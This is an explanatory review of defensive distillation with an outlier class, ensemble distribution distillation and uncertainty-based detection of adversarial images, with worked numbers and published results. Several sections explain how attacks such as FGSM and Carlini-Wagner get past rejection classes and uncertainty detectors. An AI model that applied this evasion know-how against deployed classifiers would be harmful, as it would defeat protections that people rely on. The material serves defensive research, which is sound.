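Raising α makes the student reject more inputs, and by a wider margin. A label gives the outlier class the highest probability when the variance exceeds 1/(2α) of the maximum. The last column of this table shows how far the student's outlier logit exceeds its true-class logit if the student matches the label of the most uncertain training input.

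| α | Rejection starts at | Largest outlier probability | Largest lead of the outlier logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% of the maximum | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 51% | 0.99 | 4.6 |

With α at or below 0.5, no label favours rejection. Even with α = 0.9, the rejections are fairly mild. For the digit at 60% of the maximum, the outlier logit has to be only 0.16 above the logit of the digit's own class to match the label. For a digit with no variance, the label is hard, and the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others. So the student learns to assign very high confidence to the easy digits and to favour rejection slightly for the odd ones. An attacker who wants to turn a rejection into a wrong class may have only a small gap to close, although the student's behaviour on adversarial inputs need not match its behaviour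 on training digits.

A larger N makes the variance estimate less noisy. For a single logit whose values are roughly normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, which is 47% for N = 10 and 14% for N = 100. Summing the estimates over classes reduces the relative error somewhat, depending on how strongly their logits are correlated.

Noise affects the maximum most, because the largest of 60,000 noisy estimates is usually one that came out too high. With a small N, the defender divides by too large a number, which moves all the other labels towards their true classes. A small N therefore has some of the effect of a smaller α.

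### The margin penalty

Papernot and McDaniel also add a term to the student's loss that penalises small margins between logits. It has a close relative in the attack literature. In the attack by Carlini and Wagner, the function f for a target class t is

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where Z are the logits of the altered input x'. The attacker gains nothing from a lead of more than κ. A defender can use the same expression during training, with the true class y in place of t and the weights changing instead of the input. The student then learns to keep the true class ahead by κ.

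When the term is moved from an attack to a defence, the sign and the constant are easy to get wrong, and either mistake defeats the term's purpose. Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, the highest-scoring wrong class has a logit of 4, and κ is 5. Then d, the highest wrong logit minus the true one, is −2.

| Term that training minimises | Value | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| max(d, −5) | −2 | Widens the lead of the true class until it reaches 5 |
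| max(d, 0) | 0 | None, because the digit is already classified correctly |
| max(d, 5) | 5 | None unless a wrong class leads by more than 5 |
| max(−d, −5) | 2 | Pushes the true class down until a wrong class leads by 5 |

Only the version in the first row enforces a margin, and the version in the last row would train the student to misclassify. A formula of this kind needs checking against a few numbers like these before anyone implements it.

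If the maximum includes the outlier class, the penalty pushes the true class above the outlier class even for a digit whose label gives the outlier class 0.54, so the two parts of the loss conflict. The penalty makes more sense if it covers only the wrong real classes and leaves the label to set the balance between the true class and the outlier class.

With that choice, the penalty still has an effect when cross-entropy has almost none. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong logit is the probability of that class, so at a probability of 0.001 it barely lowers the logit further. The gradient of the margin term stays at full size until the lead reaches κ.

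But a larger margin between logits does not necessarily put an image farther from a decision boundary. The student can double its margin by doubling its logits, which moves no decision boundary. A modest κ limits this because the penalty does not reward margins larger than κ.

### Where the outlier class came from

Two other groups had proposed similar extra classes earlier in 2017. Both trained them on adversarial examples, which Papernot and McDaniel wanted to avoid.

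In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues first compared batches of adversarial digits with batches of ordinary ones, using a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test told them apart every time with batches of 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples. Such a test can reveal that an attack is under way but not which inputs are adversarial, so they then trained a network to recognise adversarial inputs individually.

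They trained a first network on ordinary digits and generated adversarial examples for it. They then trained a second network on a mixture of two thirds ordinary digits and one third adversarial examples, with all the adversarial examples assigned to the outlier class, and attacked this second network. Given an adversarial digit, it may still recognise the original digit, reject the input, or choose a wrong digit. Only choosing a wrong digit counts as an error.

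| Attack on the MNIST network | Original digit recognised | Rejected | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.01% | 99.93% | 0.06% |
| JSMA, limit of 80 changes | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |

The network rejected about 0.5% of ordinary test digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Its protection came almost entirely from rejecting perturbed digits rather than recognising them.

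Results on other data varied widely. On medical data about microRNA, FGSM at its strongest setting still fooled a logistic regression model with an outlier class 87.2% of the time, compared with only 0.7% for a neural network with one. Grosse and colleagues suspected that the simpler model lacked the capacity to learn the task. On DREBIN, a set of Android apps, the defence did little even for a neural network. JSMA still evaded it, though the attacker had to change up to 5.8 features, compared with 2.3 before.

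Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, called their extra class NULL and gave it a larger share of a training example's label the more an attack had perturbed the example. They aimed only to block black-box attacks. They reasoned that an adversarial example from a surrogate model acts on the target model like a noisy version of one built for the target, and that ordinary classifiers give noisy and clean versions the same label. If confidence shifts from the original class to NULL as the perturbation grows, the target should reject a transferred example.

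The worry about weak attackers was justified. In one test, the attacker had 100 labelled digits for training a surrogate, another 50 for validation, and no access to the target network. Adversarial examples with 10% of the maximum possible perturbation made the target choose the attacker's intended class 66% of the time, and those with 20% did so 78% of the time.

Extended defensive distillation uses graded labels, as Hosseini and colleagues do, but bases the grade on the teacher's variance instead of the size of an attack. Its main attraction, according to Papernot and McDaniel, is that the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples. As a result, the student also isn't tied to the defender's choice of attack. However, the labels contain no direct information about what attacks look like, and the student trains on no adversarial examples. The model of Grosse and colleagues, by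 contrast, trains on thousands of adversarial digits labeled with the class where they belong.

### The results on MNIST

The defended student classified 97.28% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. That is 272 errors in 10,000 digits instead of 159. The student assigned fewer than 1% of legitimate digits to the outlier class. If these figures refer to the same test set, rejections account for fewer than 100 of the 272 errors, and the student must have assigned more than 172 digits to the wrong digit class, which exceeds the undefended network's total. Adding the outlier class therefore also made the student slightly worse at telling digits apart, perhaps because the labels no longer showed which digits resemble each other.

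Without the defence, three attacks caused misclassification rates of 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0%. The defended student did much better over part of the range of perturbation sizes, but adversarial examples with intermediate perturbations still evaded it. This is to be expected from the design, because a very small perturbation leaves the digit in its own class and a large one makes it strange enough to reject.

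Papernot and McDaniel also ran black-box tests, using surrogates with and without the defence. The undefended surrogates represent an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The test is more demanding when the attacker knows the method and trains a defended copy, because the examples must get past the copy's outlier class before the attacker tries them on the real target. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the student was more likely to reject black-box examples than white-box ones.

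The original defence showed the opposite order. The change suggests that the attacks now had usable gradients and that dropping the temperature removed that form of gradient masking. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because a weak defence without any masking would show the same order.

The attacks may also have understated the problem. Even against the undefended network, the three attacks failed on 4% to 9% of digits, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attacks had reached a 100% success rate on MNIST in 2016. Part of that gap could come from a limit on perturbation size, which Carlini and Wagner's attacks did not have. Still, attacks that sometimes fail against an undefended network are a rather lenient test of a defence.

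### Attacks that take the outlier class into account

An outlier class changes what counts as a successful attack, and some attacks do not account for this. FGSM raises the loss on the correct class regardless of which class gains the lost probability, so it may move the input into the outlier class, and the attack then fails despite the high loss. Tramèr and colleagues later found this kind of mistake in several of the defences they broke. Grosse and colleagues had partly guarded against it when they ran JSMA on their defended network, by always aiming at the second most likely class other than the outlier class.

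Carlini and Wagner's objective needs no such adjustment, because its maximum includes the outlier class like any other. Suppose an altered 7 has a logit of 3 for "7", 5 for "1" and 6 for the outlier class, so the student rejects it. With "1" as the target and κ = 0, the objective is 6 − 5 = 1. This is positive, so the search continues until the logit for "1" exceeds the outlier logit too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence of Grosse and colleagues on MNIST and trained it on examples from their own strong attack. When the attacker did not know about the defence and built examples on an ordinary network, the defended network rejected 98.5% of them and classified about half of the rest correctly. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, and it succeeded on every digit. The average L2 size of the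 perturbation was 2.26, only about 10% larger than the 2.05 for the undefended network.

The defence performed worse on CIFAR-10. To detect 70% of the examples from an attacker unaware of the defence, the network also had to reject 40% of ordinary images. An attacker who knew about the defence needed perturbations less than 5% larger than those needed against an undefended network. Grosse and colleagues had made no claim about CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that MNIST seems to have somewhat different security properties from CIFAR-10, and warned against evaluating a defence only on MNIST.

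This attack was not aimed at extended defensive distillation, so it does not settle how well that method would do. But it would run unchanged on Papernot and McDaniel's student, which is also a single network with one extra output. A student trained without adversarial examples seems unlikely to resist the attack better than one trained on examples from that same attack, though the margin penalty might help a little. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example would have to increase by well over 10% to show that measured uncertainty does something that adversarial examples in the outlier class did not.

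Any outlier class is also limited here because the student has to accept genuine 1s. If a 7 is gradually faded into a genuine 1, the student must begin to answer "1" at some point. It matters how early that happens and whether a person would still see a 7. FGSM examines only one direction away from each image, and as ε grows the digit tends towards noise, which is perhaps the easiest thing to reject. An attack that searches for the nearest image on which the student accepts a wrong answer is a much better test of how early the change happens.

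### The evidence since 2017

No one appears to have independently replicated extended defensive distillation, published an adaptive attack on it or publicly released code for it. Carlini's openly licensed *Defensive Distillation Attack Code* trains and attacks only the original version.

Surveys have continued to mention the method without testing it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes it in one sentence as a follow-up that addressed the numerical instabilities of the first version, which is fair with regard to the temperature. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* describes the outlier class as existing only to classify adversarial samples. This description fits the defence of Grosse and colleagues better, since the only inputs that Papernot and McDaniel's student learns to assign to that class are genuine digits.

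The lack of a published break is only weak evidence for the method. Researchers usually attack defences that report strong results on datasets people care about, and this method reported only partial protection on MNIST.

Even if the protection is real, its cause is unclear. Unlike ordinary training, the extended method adds an outlier class, sets the outlier probability from measured uncertainty, and penalises small margins. Papernot and McDaniel did not remove components one at a time (an ablation) to separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the outlier class.

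Such an experiment would not be difficult. One version would compute the labels as usual and then shuffle the outlier probabilities at random among the training digits. The student would train with the same outlier class and the same set of probabilities, but the probabilities would no longer reflect how uncertain the teacher was about each digit. If this student resisted attacks as well as the original, the measured uncertainty would not be contributing to robustness. A simpler control would give every training digit the same outlier probability, which is label smoothing with all the spare probability assigned to the outlier class. A third would keep the measured uncertainty but drop the outlier class, spreading α times the relative variance over the incorrect digit classes. A fourth would train with the margin penalty alone.

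The first of these matters most for the idea of distilling uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel argue that the teacher has information about which inputs are unusual and that the student benefits from learning it. Their results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the extra class gives the network somewhere to put unusual inputs and almost any training signal that led the network to use it would be enough.

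### The suggestion about other tasks

Papernot and McDaniel presented the method as a way to deal with some of the recent attacks and as a sign that better training techniques were worth pursuing, not as a finished defence. They suggested that transferring uncertainty from one model to another might also be useful for other tasks in adversarial settings.

Little in the method is specific to images. It needs a teacher with dropout, logits whose variance the defender can measure, and a student that can have one more output. A malware classifier or a network traffic filter meets those conditions as easily as a digit classifier does. The labels would also be no harder to produce in domains where valid adversarial examples are hard to generate, such as malware detection, where an altered program still has to run. That may be the best reason to try the method outside image classification. A model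 that predicts a quantity has no classes, so the defender couldn't add an outlier class and would have to pass on the uncertainty in another form, such as a second output trained to predict the variance.

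## Passing on a distribution of predictions instead of an average

Extended defensive distillation reduced the teacher's dropout passes on each input to a single variance number. A student can learn more from an ensemble, a group of networks that learned the same task separately, if it trains on each network's predictions and learns to reproduce their spread. One such method produces a single network that detects unfamiliar images almost as well as the ensemble it learned from. Critics have shown that similar networks trained only on class labels don't measure knowledge uncertainty properly. Learning from a real ensemble avoids part of that problem, but the student's uncertainty is only as good as the ensemble's.

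### What the average loses

Averaging can hide disagreement, as with the smudged digit and the letter H. Suppose three networks each assign probabilities to two classes. For one input they predict (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), and for another all three predict (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs.

Entropy can separate the two cases. If $\pi^{(m)}$ is the prediction of network m and H is entropy, then

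$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m \pi^{(m)}\Big)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(\pi^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} = \text{knowledge uncertainty}$$

The table gives the results in bits, which use base-2 logarithms. The earlier examples used natural logarithms, and one bit equals about 0.69 of those units.

| Predictions for the first class | Total | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
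|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference is the mutual information between the class and the choice of network. In the first row, finding out which of the three networks is right would reduce the uncertainty about the class by 0.35 bits on average. In the second row, it would not reduce it at all, because all three networks predict the same probabilities.

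The split can also be based on measures other than entropy. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) builds measures from any loss that is lowest on average when a model gives the true probabilities, such as squared error. With squared error, the same subtraction gives the disagreeing networks a total uncertainty of 0.50, of which 0.29 is data uncertainty and 0.21 is knowledge uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty is then 43% of the total, compared with 35% using entropy, so the share depends on the choice of loss. Both measures give zero knowledge uncertainty when the networks agree.

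### Early ways to distil many models

*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) distils a large number of models into a student that keeps only their average prediction. The teacher is a series of networks whose weights come from the posterior, the range of weights that remain plausible given the training data. At each step, the student trains on one sampled network's predictions for a fresh batch of inputs. Training therefore never requires storing the whole ensemble, and it needs only about twice as much memory as training an ordinary network. Because the student outputs a single probability vector, it can learn the total uncertainty but not how it is split, and it would answer (0.5, 0.5) to both inputs in the example above. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019) adds that a student with the same architecture as its teacher may perform worse than the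 teacher when the posterior is more uncertain.

A fairly simple remedy is to distil more than one average. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the method to other averages over the posterior. One such average is the mean entropy of the individual predictions, which a student could learn as an extra output. For the disagreeing networks, the student would output (0.5, 0.5) and 0.65, and subtracting 0.65 from the total uncertainty of 1 would give the knowledge uncertainty.

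*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ensemble's individual predictions instead of averaging them. The student has one shared body and a separate output head for each ensemble member. Each head learns to imitate its member, so the spread between heads replaces the spread between networks. Tran and colleagues report that this needs only slightly more parameters than an ordinary student, but the number of heads grows with the ensemble.

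### Prior Networks

A student can also output the parameters of a distribution over predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) introduced networks that do this, usually with a Dirichlet distribution. For K classes with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the Dirichlet density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

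where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The network outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class. Their ratios give the average prediction, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a larger sum $\alpha_0$ usually means less disagreement. The table shows three Dirichlets for two classes, all with an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5).

| α | Where most predictions are | Data uncertainty (bits) | Knowledge uncertainty (bits) |
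|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | Close to 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| (1, 1) | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | Close to 0 or 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In practice the network computes $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$ from its logits, so the average prediction is the softmax of those logits. The extra information is in the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect an ordinary classifier's predictions. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (4, 2) both give the first class a probability of 0.88, but $\alpha_0$ is 8.4 for the first pair and 62 for the second.

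The original Prior Networks have no ensemble to learn from, so the engineer has to choose the targets. With three classes, the target for an image of a BMW might be (101, 1, 1), which gives that class an average probability of 0.98 with little spread. The engineer also decides in advance which training images count as unfamiliar and how uncertain the network should be about them, by giving them the flat target (1, 1, 1).

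### Learning the distribution from an ensemble

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, replaced these hand-made targets with the predictions of a real ensemble. They first train M networks from different random starting weights. They run every training input through all of them and keep the M separate predictions. A single Prior Network then trains to make those predictions as likely as possible under its Dirichlet. For N inputs, with $\pi^{(im)}$ as the prediction of member m on input i, the loss is

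$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0^{(i)}) - \sum_c \ln\Gamma(\alpha_c^{(i)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_c (\alpha_c^{(i)}-1)\ln \pi_c^{(im)}\Big]$$

This loss distinguishes the two sets of predictions from the start of the section. For the networks that disagree, it is 31.3 if the student outputs α = (50, 50) and 0 if it outputs (1, 1), so the student learns a wide distribution. For the networks that all predict (0.5, 0.5), the loss is −2.1 for (50, 50) and 0 for (1, 1), so the student learns a narrow one. If the networks agree perfectly, the loss keeps falling as α grows, so no finite α minimizes it.

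Training on this loss is difficult at first. Most of the ensemble's predictions on training images put nearly all the probability on one class, but a new student's Dirichlet has most of its density near the middle, where the classes are about equally likely, and very little where the ensemble's predictions are. Malinin and colleagues address this with temperature annealing. They start with a high temperature T, dividing the ensemble's logits by T and computing the student's concentrations as $\alpha_c = e^{z_c/T}$. This flattens the ensemble's predictions, moving them much closer to the student's starting point. They then lower T to 1 during training, which restores the ensemble's original predictions. They found annealing essential for training on images.

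With annealing, the student finishes training at the temperature used at inference, so training doesn't push it toward the inflated logits that hid the gradients in defensive distillation.

### How closely the student matches the ensemble

Malinin and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task with three noisy spiral arms, one for each class. The networks in an ensemble of 100 had an average error rate of 13.21%, while the ensemble as a whole had 12.37%. A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction had an error rate of 12.39%, and a student trained on the distribution of its predictions had 12.47%. The second student separated data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty near the training data, but farther away it showed low knowledge uncertainty in some regions where the ensemble's networks disagreed. Malinin and colleagues fixed this by adding the ensemble's predictions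 on a ring of points far from the spirals to the training set, which raised the student's error rate only to 12.50%.

They then trained ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 and on two small-image datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200). The table compares the results without extra training images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The detection rows show the chance that a random image from LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, gets a higher uncertainty than a random test image from the original dataset, so 50% is no better than guessing. These rows use knowledge uncertainty where a model can measure it and total uncertainty otherwise. All figures are percentages.

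| Measure | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Student of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Error, CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Error, TinyImageNet | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Calibration error, TinyImageNet | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
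| Detection, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Detection, CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 |
| Detection, TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.4 |

The clearest gain is in detection on CIFAR-100, where the student of the distribution closes about two thirds of the gap between a single ordinary network and the ensemble. The student of the average detects slightly worse than the single network, even though it classifies more accurately. Only part of the gain comes from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The student of the distribution reaches 80.6% using total uncertainty alone, and switching to knowledge uncertainty adds 3.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the switch adds only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Malinin and colleagues expected a small gain here because these images have little data uncertainty.

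Calibration results are mixed. On all three datasets, the student trained on the distribution has a lower calibration error, but the student trained on the average scores better on the log probability of the true class.

Extra images help with detection here too. Malinin and colleagues added images from another dataset (CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 student, and CIFAR-10 for the other two) and recorded the ensemble's predictions on them. Nobody had to label these images or mark them as unfamiliar. Detection rose to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on CIFAR-100, close to the ensemble's 94.4% and 88.4%. An ordinary Prior Network with the same extra images scored higher on CIFAR-10, at 95.8%, but its calibration error was 12.0% there and 37.9% on CIFAR-100. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the choice of extra images, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to Prior Networks.

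All these tests used natural images from other datasets, not images that an attacker had altered to look familiar.

### Where the match breaks down

On unfamiliar images, the student was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble. Malinin and colleagues suggest this is because the Dirichlet is too simple a shape. If half the members of an ensemble give the first of two classes a probability of 0.3 and the other half give it 0.7, a Dirichlet can't have separate peaks at those two values. The best fit is about (3.1, 3.1), which peaks at 0.5, a prediction that no member made. The loss also heavily penalises giving almost no density to a prediction that some member made, so the student tends to learn a distribution that is too wide. The excess uncertainty did little harm to detection, because unfamiliar images still had higher uncertainty than familiar ones, but it prevented the student from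 fully matching the ensemble's calibration. Malinin and colleagues suggest that mixtures of Dirichlets might work better.

Another problem is that the members of an ensemble mostly agree on the images they were trained on, so a student trained on the same images learns little about their disagreement. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, found that ordinary distillation transfers diversity poorly, especially when the networks make almost no errors on the training set. They searched for perturbed inputs on which the members disagreed and trained the student on those, which made its predictions more diverse and improved its performance.

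Other researchers have changed the form of the student's output. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach more generally and reports predictions about as good as those of standard distillation. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends it to models that predict quantities, such as the distance of objects in a photograph. This is one way to handle such models, for which an outlier class makes no sense.

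Park and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, still consider the transfer of uncertainty unsolved. They write that existing techniques struggle with it partly because smaller networks tend to vary less. Their method treats each member of the ensemble as a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, and estimates its mean and covariance. They report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks and good results when fine-tuning language models.

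In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) train a student to output a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single distribution over predictions. The range might be 0.1 to 0.9 for the three disagreeing networks, and would shrink to the single value 0.5 for the three that agree. The engineer doesn't have to choose a shape such as the Dirichlet, but the range doesn't show whether most members' predictions were near its middle or its ends. Wang and colleagues report that their student detects unfamiliar inputs at least as well as several existing methods.

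### Can one network represent knowledge uncertainty?

The main criticism concerns evidential deep learning, a family of methods in which one network outputs a distribution over predictions, usually a Dirichlet. Most of these methods train the network on class labels, without an ensemble. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the usual losses do not reward the network for accurate estimates of its epistemic uncertainty.

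In their example, a network has seen ten tosses of a coin, five of them heads, and must output a distribution over the probability of heads. Many methods compute the ordinary loss for each possible probability and average it over the network's distribution. If the network is completely certain that the probability is 0.5, its average loss is 1 bit. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, its average loss is 1.44 bits. Complete certainty therefore gives the lower loss after ten tosses, just as it would after ten million. Other methods average the predictions before computing the loss, but then every distribution with an average of 0.5 has the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine the spread.

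The usual remedy is to add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a flat distribution, but the network's uncertainty then depends heavily on λ. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found an entropy of zero for λ = 0.00001 and 9.96 for λ = 10, out of a maximum of 9.97. At λ = 0.1, entropy fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the amount of uncertainty is arbitrary than that the network ignores new data.

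Labels carry too little information to teach a network a distribution over probabilities. A network expects heads half the time whether it knows that a coin's probability is 0.5 or knows nothing about the coin. To learn the distribution in the ordinary way, it would need a sample of probability vectors. Bengs and colleagues write that such data "cannot exist even in principle", because the true probability for a given input is a constant. Their *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the result to wide classes of losses for both classification and regression, though not to every conceivable loss. They conclude that learning about knowledge uncertainty requires a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which probabilities are plausible.

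Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, agree with the criticism but claim that the 2022 proofs contain an error, because they use 0 as the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution when it should be minus infinity. Their own proof covers a wide group of methods that apply the penalty to each training example. With a flat prior, the best possible network outputs

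$$\alpha_c(x) = 1 + \frac{p(c \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where p(c | x) is the true probability of class c. The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. For a fair coin, λ = 0.1 gives (6, 6) and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.058 bits, and λ = 0.01 gives (51, 51) and 0.007 bits. The engineer can thus make the network about eight times as certain without showing it another toss. In experiments on real data, the measured knowledge uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

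These networks can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compared their uncertainty estimates with the spread of predictions from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn training set. The two differed substantially, especially where there were no training data. But detection only requires a network to assign more uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, which it can do even when the amounts are wrong. Shen and colleagues similarly regard these networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs rather than measures of uncertainty.

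A distilled model can rank uncertainty well but still misjudge its amount. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains six small models in three pairs, with each pair imitating one member of a group of larger models. Before this training, the small models' uncertainty estimates already had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the target. The training raised it only slightly, to 0.917, but cut the typical error in the amount from 0.327 to 0.204. Another distillation method had almost the same rank correlation, 0.918, but an error of 0.314. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that a student has learned the right amount of uncertainty.

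### Why a real ensemble helps

An ensemble produces many probability vectors for each input, which labels don't provide, and the student can fit a distribution to them with an ordinary loss. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend distillation as the best use of networks that output distributions. They tested Malinin and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it detected unfamiliar and misclassified images better than methods without an ensemble, especially on CIFAR-100. They also tested S2D, whose student learns the distribution of predictions from dropout passes.

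However, these vectors are samples of what a training procedure produces, not of the true probability. Whether their spread represents knowledge uncertainty depends on why the networks differ. Suppose 100 networks each estimate a fair coin's probability of heads from their own ten tosses. The standard deviation of their estimates is about 0.16, and it falls to about 0.016 with 1,000 tosses each. A student that copies this spread becomes more certain as the data grow, as it should.

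Now suppose that all 100 networks are trained on the same ten tosses and differ only in their random starting weights. If training works properly, they all arrive at the same estimate, even though ten tosses are too few to estimate the coin's bias reliably. Neither the networks nor a student that copies them perfectly would then show any knowledge uncertainty. Image classifiers are more complicated, and networks with different starting weights do disagree on unfamiliar images. But that disagreement comes from the randomness of training and need not match how much the data leave undetermined. Malinin and colleagues built their ensembles this way, training networks on the same data from different starting weights.

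Shen and colleagues' own method trains each network on a different random subset of the data, then distils the resulting ensemble into a student. The student's knowledge uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it was among the best in their detection tests. However, the engineer has to train many networks before training the student. The method also assumes that, with enough data, the networks' predictions will agree on familiar inputs but still differ on unfamiliar ones. If all the networks make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, the ensemble will show little knowledge uncertainty, and a student that matches it perfectly will be just as confident.

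## Whether transferred uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs

A student that reproduces an ensemble's uncertainty about unfamiliar photographs may still fail as a defence, because an attacker can search for inputs on which it is both wrong and certain. Detectors based on uncertainty catch many adversarial examples when the attacker doesn't account for the detector. When the attacker does, a detector that uses dropout forces larger changes to the input but rarely stops the attack. A distilled ensemble looks even weaker. In one test on CIFAR-10, the student was more certain about altered images than about the originals, even though the attack ignored its uncertainty.

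The case for transferring uncertainty as a defence needs four claims to hold:

1. Adversarial inputs lie away from the training data.
2. The teacher is uncertain about inputs away from its training data.
3. The student learns this uncertainty well enough to show it on adversarial inputs.
4. The attacker can't lower the uncertainty while keeping the wrong answer.

The last claim is the hardest to establish, because even if most adversarial inputs made the student uncertain, an attacker would only need to find one that did not.

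### Are adversarial inputs unusual?

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images fill. Moving along the manifold can change what an image shows, so a change that fools the network but not a person should lead off it. This is an intuition rather than a proof, since writing a digit with a slightly thicker pen also preserves its meaning but produces a natural image. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) is more careful and predicts higher uncertainty for adversarial images "if they indeed lie outside" the training distribution. Its dropout networks did separate adversarial images from natural ones, though it adds that much more research is needed.

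Feinman and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty as the variance of its output probabilities over 50 dropout passes, before and after an attack. The table gives the percentage of images whose uncertainty rose. It includes two versions of an attack that applies FGSM repeatedly. One stops as soon as the network makes an error, and the other continues for a fixed number of steps.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
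|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| Repeated FGSM, stopped at the first error | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Repeated FGSM, continued well past it | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 98.5 | 92.9 |

Most of the table supports the idea, but the continued attack is a serious exception. On CIFAR-10 its perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.14, more than four times the 0.48 of the version that stopped early, yet uncertainty rose for only 4% of the images. A likely explanation is that dropout variance is high near a decision boundary, where switching off a few units can change the answer. An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image right next to the boundary. The detector may therefore respond more to closeness to the boundary than to distance from the data, and an attacker can move the image away from the boundary by taking more steps.

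Feinman and colleagues expected uncertainty to miss some cases, so they added a density estimate, which compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. For the continued attack on CIFAR-10, density fell for 98.8% of images. They also tested a detector that combined both measures, using attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The detector ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy one 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

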